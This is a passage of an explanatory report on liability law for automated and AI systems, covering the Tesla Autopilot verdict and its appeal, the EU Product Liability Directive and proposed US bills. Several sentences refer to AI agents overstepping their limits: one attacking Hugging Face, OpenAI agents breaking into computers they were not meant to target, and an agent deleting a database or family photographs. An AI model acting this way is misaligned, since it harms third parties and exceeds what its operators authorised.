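The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February to set the verdict aside.

In July several groups asked the federal appeals court in Atlanta to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla over an Autopilot crash. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished so heavily when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three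 times Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to include features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August.

The foundation confuses two questions. The division of responsibility determines how much of the victims' loss each party should pay, while punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. A firm can be a third responsible for a death and still have knowingly ignored a danger. The jury also didn't treat McGee as a moral crumple zone, since it held both him and Tesla responsible. But Autopilot was a finished product that a driver was supposed to supervise, so the case is a better guide to accidents with deployed agents than to what happens inside a developer's laboratory.

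### New rules in Europe and Washington

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. This rule is much like the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a security update.

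Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data that they use only for work. Somebody could therefore claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs, but PocketOS and Hugging Face could not, because they are companies. Hugging Face's claim would also fail because nobody had put the agent that harmed it on the market. Free open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any business. In most cases a company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a great deal for AI models, because developers often can't explain their models' behaviour.

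Members of the US Congress have proposed several changes. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

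That description fits the attack on Hugging Face, which falls outside the European directive and far below the Future of Life Institute's thresholds. It also seems to leave out crimes that a user commits with a model's help, so it would avoid most of Ramakrishnan's objections about misuse. But courts would have to decide what counts as unintended. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into computers, but not the ones they attacked, and an agent that deletes a database may have had permission to delete files. The draft would also let the government place its own evaluators inside AI companies, which would help counter the companies' incentive not to look for risks. Most of the draft's measures, though, would not take effect for 18 months.
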